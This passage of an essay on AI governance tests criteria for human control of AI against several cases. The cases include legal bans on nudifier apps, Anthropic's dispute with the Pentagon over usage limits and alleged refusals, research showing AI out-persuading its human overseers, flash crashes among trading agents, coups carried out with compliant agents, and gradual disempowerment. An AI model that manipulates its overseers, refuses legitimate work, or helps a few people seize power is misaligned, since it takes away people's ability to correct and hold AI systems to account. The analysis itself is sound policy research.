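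Qubit reports that the AI researcher Toby Walsh does not think fines will deter companies this rich, and wants their executives to face criminal liability. That would put the risk on the people with the most power over how a company tests its agents. But a court would have to connect an executive's decision to a particular test run, which is difficult unless the company had made someone responsible for the run before it started.

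## Whether a society can exclude uses that pay

Penalties can make a company more careful with an AI system, but sometimes the people affected want nobody to use such a system at all. One example is the nudifier, software that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. Its user may have complete control over it. It makes only the images he asks for, he can stop it at any moment, and a log can show that he is responsible for them. The woman in the photograph has no control over any of this and may not know the images exist.

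The invoice agent that pays small suppliers 90 days late is a milder case. Its managers do not want to stop the practice, because each late payment works as an interest-free loan to the firm. The suppliers want it to stop but cannot use any of the firm's controls.

The seventh criterion therefore requires that a society can refuse a use of AI that it judges unacceptable and make the refusal hold even when the use is profitable. This is a question of control as well as ordinary politics. If control means that people determine what a system does, it matters which people, and those who neither own nor operate a system can usually influence it only through law. The criterion doesn't prescribe how much a society should exclude. A country that chose to allow nudifiers would still meet it, as long as it could have banned them effectively. Unlike an order to halt one system, an exclusion covers every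 system of a kind, including those that nobody has built yet.

### Deciding, enforcing and sustaining

Lawmakers first have to define what they are forbidding. Since February 2025 the EU has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work. Software that analyzes job applicants' facial expressions probably breaks this ban if it labels an applicant as nervous. But if it converts the same expressions into a competence score, its maker can argue that it doesn't infer emotion.

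Somebody then has to enforce the decision by noticing the forbidden use, finding out who is behind it and making them stop or pay. Enforcement is weak when it depends on the victims to act. In the EU, a supplier whose customer pays late can claim interest and at least €40 in compensation, but a small supplier that fears losing the customer may never claim either.

The exclusion also has to last. In December 2020, New Orleans banned its police from using facial recognition. The city council lifted much of the ban in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime.

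### Two firms and a use that neither wants

Competition can push firms to use AI in a way that leaves them all worse off. Suppose two firms sell similar products, and each could add an AI feature that manipulates customers into buying more. The table shows what one firm earns, in millions of euros, depending on whether each firm adds the feature.

| | The rival abstains | The rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
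| The firm abstains | 10 | 6 |
| The firm deploys | 14 | 8 |

If the rival abstains, the firm gains 4 by deploying the feature. If the rival deploys it, the firm gains 2 by deploying it too. So each firm deploys, and both end up with 8 instead of 10. This can happen even if neither firm is greedy or reckless and both sincerely support a ban.

A ban changes the result only if it carries a large enough expected penalty, which is the chance of detection p multiplied by the fine F. Abstaining becomes the better choice whatever the rival does when:

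p × F > 4

If regulators detect one violation in four, the fine must exceed €16 million. That is more than the €14 million a lone deployer earns in total, so a firm with no other assets could not pay it. If regulators detect four in five, a fine just over €5 million is enough.

A penalty too small to deter both firms can still deter one. With an expected penalty of 3, a firm does better by deploying if its rival abstains (11 against 10), but by abstaining if its rival deploys (6 against 5). The likely result is that one firm breaks the law and takes business from the firm that obeys it.

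The firms might both abstain without a law if they expect to compete for many years and each can see what the other does. Either could announce that it will abstain for as long as its rival does. A firm that breaks this understanding gains 4 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year, so it does better to abstain if it values each year's profit at more than two-thirds of the previous year's. The understanding is harder to sustain with twenty firms, or when a firm expects the first year to decide who survives.

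The example is also a fairly easy case, because the firms do better if both abstain than if both deploy. If each earned 12 when both deployed, both would have reason to oppose the ban, and the expected penalty would have to exceed 6 to deter them.

### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to act. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

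Collingridge doubted that forecasts would ever be good enough to solve this. He advised people to prefer technologies they can later correct or abandon. For a firm with an invoice agent, that could mean keeping staff who know how to pay suppliers by hand. If every firm in a country had let those staff go, the government could not ban such agents without disrupting payments across the economy.

European lawmakers acted late on nudifiers. The AI Act they adopted in 2024 did not ban them. They added the ban in 2026, after an outcry over the chatbot Grok, which had briefly let users of X make sexualised images of real people, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. By then the most popular nudifier sites had millions of visitors. An app called DeepNude had caused a similar outcry in 2019, so a lack of information does not fully explain the delay, and lawmakers may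 know about a harm for years before they consider it urgent.

### How much did past exclusions cost?

People who think that societies can refuse a technology often point to blinding lasers. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, has protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). States agreed on the laser protocol in 1995, before armies relied on such weapons. It forbids lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but allows lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if they sometimes blind somebody by accident. Armies gave up little, since they had other ways to disable enemy soldiers and kept the lasers they valued most. The protocol is therefore good evidence that states can exclude a weapon early, but only weak evidence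 that they would give up one they expected to win wars with.

Human reproductive cloning is a similar case. Many countries banned it after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997. Nobody is known to have done it since, even in the United States, which has no federal law against it. But Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A doctor who offered cloning to people would have faced miscarriages, sick infants and lawsuits, and would have had few customers, because fertility clinics could already help most couples who wanted a child. The bans, the risks and the low demand all discouraged cloning, so we can't tell how much the bans contributed.

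Exclusions have often failed when the excluded use offered a large advantage. At The Hague in 1899, states agreed not to drop explosives from balloons or similar craft for five years. They renewed the ban in 1907, but by then aircraft looked much more useful, and powers such as Germany and France did not sign. Both sides bombed cities from the air in the First World War.

The best counterexample is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which led countries to phase out CFCs, the ozone-destroying chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans, although companies made good money from them. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, which offset some of their losses. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which left little to gain from moving production abroad. The treaty still needed policing. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Other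 researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted.

AI Impacts, a research group, has studied technologies that people approached with restraint even though somebody had a strong incentive to pursue them. Three of its cases are less clear than they first look.

| Technology | What it offered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere) | Cheap cooling for the whole world, but little income for whoever paid for it | Researchers gave up even small outdoor experiments after protests |
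| Nuclear power in the United States | Electricity without smoke, at construction costs that rose steeply in the 1970s | Utilities almost stopped ordering reactors but kept running those they had |
| Human challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines (infecting volunteers on purpose) | Possibly an earlier vaccine, worth a great deal to the public and to the first manufacturer | Developers relied on ordinary trials; Britain infected its first volunteers in 2021, when vaccines were already in use |

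The nuclear case is especially hard to interpret because public opposition led to stricter rules, which raised costs. Probably society refused the technology and utilities also stopped buying it because it had become too expensive. AI Impacts was looking for examples of restraint, so its collection also can't show how often restraint succeeds.

In all of these cases, the important figure was how much better the use was than the best permitted alternative, like the 4 in the example of the two firms. Makers of CFCs earned a lot from them but could earn nearly as much from something else. The difference may also be small for some AI uses, since a shop that may not manipulate its customers can still advertise to them. But a nudifier site has no lawful product to fall back on, so an exclusion has to outweigh the incentive of its entire income.

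### The European Union's prohibitions

The AI Act's original prohibitions took effect in February 2025. Malay Mail's *EU regulators detail eight harmful AI practices to be banned* (2025) lists them:

- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack
- social scoring based on unrelated personal data
- predicting crimes from personal characteristics alone
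- collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases
- detecting emotions at work or in education
- manipulating people by deception or subliminal techniques
- exploiting weaknesses that come with age or disability
- inferring political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

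Some of these bans probably cost European companies very little, since few of them sold social scores. The exclusion is less complete where demand was stronger. Police wanted live facial recognition, and the law lets them use it in some circumstances. Clearview AI, an American company, built a database of billions of faces from the internet. Several European data protection authorities had already fined it tens of millions of euros under older law, which the company argued did not apply to it.

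The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit or intimate content without the consent of the person shown. Companies may not sell or use such systems in the EU, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with the same maximum fines. An app that can remove clothing from pictures remains legal if it has adequate technical safeguards against abuse, such as training the model to refuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026).

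Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest sites were still online on the ban's first day. He and Benjamin Shultz found that people in at least two EU countries could still reach nine of the ten most popular. They uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman to each site. A press release from Austria's Green party, Grüne (2026), gives more of their results. None of the sites rejected the picture, and five produced a nude for free. The ten sites had about 6.3 million visits from the EU in October 2026 and more than 38 million worldwide. Nine mentioned consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box for the user to tick.

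Regulators could hardly have closed these sites on the first day, so the test is only a baseline for judging the ban later. But delays in appointing national regulators are another reason to expect slow enforcement. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed theirs, and the appointments in eleven other countries were temporary, according to UA.News.

The size of the fine matters less for these sites than the chance of collecting it. Suppose an anonymous operator abroad earns €2 million a year, and European regulators have a 2% chance of identifying him and making him pay. Even the maximum fine of €35 million amounts to an expected penalty of only €700,000, so he does better by carrying on. But regulators know where to find a multinational with offices in Europe, and can collect from it.

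This is a good argument for targeting the companies that nudifier sites depend on. All ten sites use Cloudflare, which helps deliver and protect websites, and eight let users log in with a Google account. At least five accept payment through Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Apple Pay or Revolut. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep nudifiers off their services. Its announcement does not mention a similar request to Cloudflare or the payment companies, although operators have much less reason to run a site that can't take payments.

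### Relocation and open models

Relocation is a serious problem for any ban that can't be enforced beyond a country's borders. In the example of the two firms, suppose the rival moves abroad, where nobody can fine it. It deploys the feature and earns 14, while the law-abiding firm earns 6. Without the ban, each would have earned 8. The ban has shifted business to the violator, and customers still face the feature.

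Governments usually respond by regulating the market as well as the producer. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a system in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules worked similarly. Both depend on being able to stop a product at the border. Customs officers can stop a tank of gas, but a government needs an internet provider, search engine or payment company to help block a website.

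Before the ban took effect, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Targeted and Ignored* that most sexual deepfakes are on small, often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That is about one in six of the Parliament's women, but they found manipulated images of eight women, and many of the others had only a page with their name or a link to a nudifier beside their biography. They want search engines to drop seized sites automatically, and want app stores, payment companies and hosts to have a legal duty to check whom they serve.

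They also want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is harder to enforce because someone who makes a fake nude on his own computer needs no website and makes no payment, so there is no company to fine.

Still, an incomplete exclusion can do a lot of good. Tens of millions of visits a month suggest that many people prefer a website that does the work for them. If the websites disappeared, some users would learn to run a model at home, but others wouldn't bother. Open models weaken the case for a ban most when a single violation is catastrophic, because even a 90% reduction in violators wouldn't be enough.

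### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the same UN convention for more than a decade. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to develop an international instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A group of government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

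This is some progress. The experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. But the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

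States are still deciding whether to adopt binding rules, and the procedure favours those that oppose them. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure. A majority could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not join.

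Autonomous weapons are also much more militarily useful than blinding lasers were. A drone that selects its own target can keep attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link, and nothing else does this as cheaply. Enforcement would be difficult too. An inspector can examine a laser, but a drone that waits for a human command may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second. Nobody can fine a major power, so each state would have to rely on its rivals' restraint without being able to check it.

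States agree more easily to exclude a use of AI when automation offers them less. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) cites a 2024 White House framework that forbade US agencies from using AI to remove the human from decisions on nuclear weapons. A president gains little by handing that decision to AI, and a mistake could destroy the country.

### When a company refuses on its own

Where no law excludes a use, a developer can refuse to supply it. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected the defense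 secretary's demand that it drop these limits. On 3 March he designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred its products from Pentagon contracts, including those held by other contractors.

He did this under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The courts ruled differently partly because the laws define the risk differently, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The dissenting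 judge in Washington thought the second law also required malicious intent (Steptoe, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*).

The government's case has merit. According to Steptoe, it offered evidence that Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and that the company had called a possible operation a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that a model might refuse requests during a military operation and that people could die as a result. An elected government can also reasonably object to a private supplier setting limits on its armed forces.

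A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from another supplier. Designating the supplier a security risk also affects its business with other contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) observes that the ruling could let the government use this power against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If so, a company that refuses a use risks its business with other contractors as well as the government sale.

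Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). No court has confirmed that figure, and the company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so the refusal did not ruin it. A smaller company might not have survived. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

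The lawsuit will not exclude either use, whoever wins. If Anthropic won, the limits on Claude would be protected, but the Pentagon could buy another model without those limits. Only Congress could exclude these uses for every supplier.

### Pledges that companies dropped

A company can also abandon its own limits. In 2018, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, after employees protested against its work analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. It removed the pledge in February 2025, and two senior executives wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI.

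In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Its position is close to that of the firm that earns 6 by abstaining alone. In the same month, the company kept its limits on weapons and surveillance despite pressure from its own government. So even sincere pledges can be unreliable, because outsiders cannot tell in advance which ones a company will keep when they become expensive.

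On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Because it includes several competitors, it could in principle solve the problem of abstaining alone. The accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and these measures might help reveal whether a company keeps its word. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it faces no fine. In the two-firm example, better information without a penalty helps only if the firms expect to punish each other.

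### Lost benefits, and who decides

Exclusions can also do harm. If human challenge trials would have brought a Covid-19 vaccine even a month earlier, avoiding them may have led to many deaths. Countries that turned away from nuclear power often burned more coal, which kills far more people for the same amount of electricity. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people an earlier vaccine would have saved.

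Lawmakers can reduce a ban's drawbacks by prohibiting a particular use and leaving the underlying technology alone. The EU's ban on detecting emotions at work, for instance, has an exception for medical and safety purposes, so an employer may still use software that notices when a pilot is exhausted. But a narrow ban is easier to evade, and a nudifier site can present its tick-box as the safeguard that makes it legal. An expiry date also helps because lawmakers must review the evidence again before renewing the ban, though it gives the industry another chance to lobby against it.

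The power to exclude uses of AI can be abused. A government could ban AI tools that help journalists search leaked documents by calling the tools a security threat. An established company could support a ban mainly because it would hurt a new competitor. State power alone therefore can't satisfy the criterion. The people affected need a say in the decision, public reasons for it, and a way to reverse it through a court or election.

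Even a democratic procedure may neglect losses that are spread across many people. Suppose a large firm's AI invoice agent pays 1,000 small suppliers late, and each loses €200 a year. The firm gains €200,000 a year, enough to pay a lobbyist, while no single supplier has much reason to spend a day writing to a legislator. The government might have the power to stop the practice but never consider it. Suppliers can partly overcome this by forming an association to complain about their combined €200,000 loss.

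## Cases in which every criterion is met and control is still lacking

To test whether meeting all seven criteria guarantees control, we need a definition of control that doesn't already include them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a hospital may control its software while its patients have no say. People can also lose control of what they care about without any AI system gaining control of it.

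### A hospital that cannot do without its system

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to assign beds, order drugs and schedule staff. The agent has narrow authority, enforced permissions, good logs and a named owner. The medical director can halt it at any moment, and the wards can then run safely for two days on printed schedules. But the thirty planners who used to do this work have left. If the agent develops a fault that takes three weeks to fix, the hospital must either use a faulty system or send patients elsewhere. The stop works, but the hospital fails a further condition:

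time it can manage without the system ≥ time needed to repair or replace the system

This also affects how the director responds to a doubtful alert. Suppose a real fault would do €10 million of harm. If planners can take over, a pause costs €20,000 and is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being true. If a pause means closing wards at a cost of €4 million, the chance has to exceed 40%. She has the same button in both cases, but she can rarely justify pressing it in the second.

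A grid operator has even less time, because electricity supply and demand must match every second. According to the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), if a system cannot stop at once, someone must establish beforehand that it will run safely until it reaches a safe state, even if parts of it, including the AI, fail. A ship, for example, may need several days to reach port.

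Hospitals keep backup generators and test them, so their dependence on electricity is not usually seen as a loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly argue that delegation alone does not disempower people, because they may keep decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

A stricter reading of the fourth criterion covers this case. The deployer must be able to keep the system halted until it is repaired or replaced. That may require trained staff or a second supplier, which cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong. A second supplier helps little if its system runs on the same faulty model.

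### Overseers whom the system persuades

An agent may be able to talk its overseer into a bad decision. Unlike automation bias, persuasion can work on someone who reads every word and weighs the arguments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with skilled human persuaders. The researchers, most of them from AISI and the University of Oxford, released the study in June and later added a follow-up survey. Their four experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about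 a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

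The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves, had spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers by 6.6 pence.

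AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

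This is only indirect evidence about overseers. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, with no duty to check anything, and the researchers had told the models to persuade them. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an agent's persuasion only has to last until a clerk approves a payment, and the money may be gone by the time she has doubts.

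The firm could limit how many claims the agent can make by having it fill in fixed fields instead of writing freely. Shorter messages alone may not protect her, since the slowed AI was still as persuasive as coached debaters. The University of York's article recommends that overseers also get knowledge from sources independent of the system, and warns that human control may otherwise be illusory.

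The fifth criterion already requires knowledge, so we only need to read it more strictly. The overseer must be able to get the important facts from a source the agent does not write, such as a delivery record or a phone call to the supplier. Sometimes no such source exists, for example when an agent proposes a design that no available engineer can evaluate. The person who approves the design then has less control, however carefully she reads the proposal.

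### Interactions that nobody controls

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, then recovered most of it within the hour. During this "flash crash", a financial firm, Waddell & Reed, was using a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track an index of large American companies. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the firm could instead have sold the contracts as a block or managed the sale itself.

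The 9% limit can still allow heavy selling, because trading volume can rise without any more investors wanting to buy. If fast-trading programs pass 10,000 contracts back and forth in a minute, the selling program sells 900 in the next minute. If they pass 50,000, it sells 4,500, which pushes the price down further and may prompt other programs to sell.

During the crash, each firm could stop its own trading program, but no firm could stop the interaction between programs. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at one of the two agencies that investigated the crash, found that there was "no one culprit" and described how traders spread the disruption to other markets within minutes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

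The 2010 programs were not AI agents, but *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reports flash crashes in a simulated market where agents based on language models traded. A large sell program lowered the price by 2.6%. With 200 agents running on a DeepSeek model, that fall became a flash crash in 32% of runs, and with 300 agents in 94%. Agents running on a Gemini model bought some of the falling shares, but 600 of them still caused a crash in 58% of runs. Agents running on a third model, Luna, did not trade on price changes alone and made no difference. Nobody had attacked or tampered with any of the agents. Real markets may behave differently, but testing a single agent would not have revealed the problem.

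Keeping agents apart only partly protects against extreme losses. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that share no AI model, instructions or tools. In the model, they still carry a risk of extreme losses because they respond to each other, and do so more strongly when conditions are bad. Dividing them into 16 separate groups reduces the extra loss in the worst cases to about a fifth, and dividing them into 64 reduces it to about a tenth.

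Invoice agents could produce a similar result. Suppose 1,000 firms owe money to the same wholesaler, and a false report spreads that the wholesaler is about to go bankrupt. Each firm's agent withholds payment until the firm has its goods. This is prudent for each firm, but together the agents bankrupt a healthy business. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this correlated decision-making and compares it to a bank run. A clerk who overrules her firm's agent can't save the wholesaler and may lose her firm's money.

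This case calls for a new criterion. Where many systems act on the same surroundings, some institution must be able to observe their combined effect and slow or halt it. The first six criteria concern a single system and the people around it, and the seventh lets a society forbid a use, which does not help if it wants to keep the use and prevent the crash. Nobody can pause the invoice agents of 1,000 firms, but stock exchanges already suspend trading when prices move too far. In 2010, prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second pause in E-Mini trading.

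### Perfect control in the wrong hands

Suppose a president and a dozen allies control the AI agents that run a country's police communications, tax records and surveillance drones. The agents never exceed their authority, they log every order, and they stop when told to. Shortly before an election, the group uses them to find and detain the leaders of the opposition.

All seven criteria may have been met the day before the group acted, including the seventh, because parliament still had the power to ban this use of the agents. The group acted before parliament could use that power, and afterwards nobody outside the group can enforce a ban.

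Meeting the first six criteria makes such a plan easier. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, delay or warn others. Agents that carry out every order from the top can do much of the same work without those risks.

Developers could train agents to refuse plainly unlawful orders. This need not reduce human control, since an agent can refuse to compile a list of dissidents and still switch off when told to. But a group with the power to retrain the agents could remove the refusal, so the state would have to divide that power, for example by requiring approval from both a ministry and an independent court. Dividing it also slows legitimate changes, so governments will be tempted to create an exception for emergencies, which a group planning a coup could use.

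The president is identifiable, and the logs prove what he ordered, but nobody can hold him to account. The sixth criterion should therefore be read more strictly, to require that the people who control a system answer to someone who can remove them and whose power does not depend on that system.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without a coup or a sudden takeover by AI. Their argument has roughly five premises and a conclusion:

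1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy.
2. These systems also serve people because they depend on them, as employers depend on workers and governments on taxpayers.
3. AI will increasingly replace human labour and thinking in all three, partly because of competitive pressure.
4. As the systems come to need people less, they have less incentive to serve them.
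5. Deliberate control weakens as well, and losses in one area speed up losses in the others.
6. So people could permanently lose their influence, even if each AI system does what its designers intended.

For example, a government that relies on income tax has a financial reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have more reason to please those companies. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in human extinction, because people need substantial resources to live well.

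*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the step from lost wages to lost power. Even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own the companies and receive their income. As consumers, they would still influence culture, and people in political office would have no obvious reason to give it up. A slow process would also give people time to understand it and respond. The essay concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. Its author guesses that each of those outcomes is ten times more likely than one in which technical alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power.

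This criticism makes it less likely that everybody would lose power, but people who own no shares could still lose theirs. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it. A defender of the argument could compare the owners to the British monarch, in whose name the government still collects taxes, although he has no say in how it spends them. But British kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Parliament fought a war against Charles I and had him beheaded.

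Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, although people usually notice major changes, argue about them and organise against them. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. However, a strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and the fourth premise describes the loss of that kind of leverage. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, when people have the least evidence that they need it.

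In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter claims that corrigibility, roughly an AI system's acceptance of human correction, would solve the problem of gradual disempowerment. Corrigibility would help if the public could correct every system at once. But if each agent accepts correction only from its own firm, a firm that corrects its agent when its competitors don't may lose business to them.

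No society has yet gone through this process, and Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their classification of ways to lose control because it is so uncertain. If it did happen, there might be no single day on which a society stopped meeting the criteria. It could still forbid a given use each year, but would give up slightly more by doing so than the year before. This case therefore makes sense only if control is a matter of degree.

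Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence, so governments should monitor how hard it would be to take work back from AI. A tax office could estimate every year how long it would take to become able to operate without AI. If the estimate rose from three months to three years, the government would have a warning while it could still act.

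### Brakes and defibrillators

Some systems fail a criterion and still seem to be under control. Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to approve the braking, a car moving at 50 km/h would travel about another 21 metres. An implanted defibrillator gives the heart an electric shock when it detects a life-threatening rhythm. By then the patient may be unconscious and unable to approve or stop the shock.

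Both devices make mistakes. A car may brake for a shadow and cause the driver behind to crash into it, and a defibrillator may misread a harmless fast rhythm and shock a patient who is awake. Nobody can intervene in time, so both devices fail the fourth criterion if it applies to every action. Yet the defibrillator gives the patient more control in the sense that Chin and colleagues use, because her goal is to survive a cardiac arrest and she is more likely to do so with a device that acts without her input.

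According to the University of York's article, when people have no time to override a system, they control it by deciding whether to deploy it, and they need more confidence in it beforehand. With an implanted defibrillator, for example, the patient agrees to the implant, and her doctor chooses the heart rate at which it acts. The device records each shock, so the doctor can review them and adjust the settings. The doctor can also turn the shocks off, as some patients ask near the end of their lives. People can therefore interrupt the system between actions, but not during one.

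Prior authorisation and later review can replace interruption only under certain conditions.

| | Would waiting for a person defeat the purpose? | What could one wrong action do? | Who can accept that risk? | Can a review prevent the next error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Yes | Cause a crash from behind | A public regulator, because other drivers have not agreed to it | Yes, through a recall or an update |
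| Implanted defibrillator | Yes | Give a painful, occasionally dangerous shock | The patient | Yes, through new settings |
| Invoice agent | No, most payments can wait a few hours | Lose €5,000 | The firm | Yes, through new limits |
| Automatic retaliation for a suspected nuclear attack | Perhaps | Start a nuclear war | Nobody, on behalf of everyone it could kill | No |

The firm can justify skipping approval for small payments only because each could cause only a small loss, so it shouldn't skip approval for large payments just because approvals are inconvenient.

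Reviews also have to keep up with how often the system acts. A defibrillator may go years without giving a shock, so a doctor can examine each shock. A trading agent, however, may repeat the same mistake a thousand times before anybody reads its log.

The authorisation must also be specific. A driver who relies on emergency braking knows what the car will do, even if she doesn't know when. A manager who authorises an agent to "defend the network" has agreed to actions he can't foresee, some of which might damage other people's computers.

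When people can't interrupt a system during an action, several other criteria become more important. The defibrillator is acceptable partly because it can do very little besides regulate a heartbeat, keeps good records, and has a manufacturer and a doctor who answer for it. Other criteria can also matter less for some systems. An agent that only drafts payments for a clerk to enter needs no payment gate, because it has no access to the bank.

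Control is also a matter of degree in these cases. A driver whose car brakes automatically has less control at that moment than if she had braked in time herself, but more control over whether she gets home safely. Automatic retaliation has no similar benefit to offset the control people give up. A later review cannot make up for a nuclear war that began with a false alarm, however little time there was to decide.
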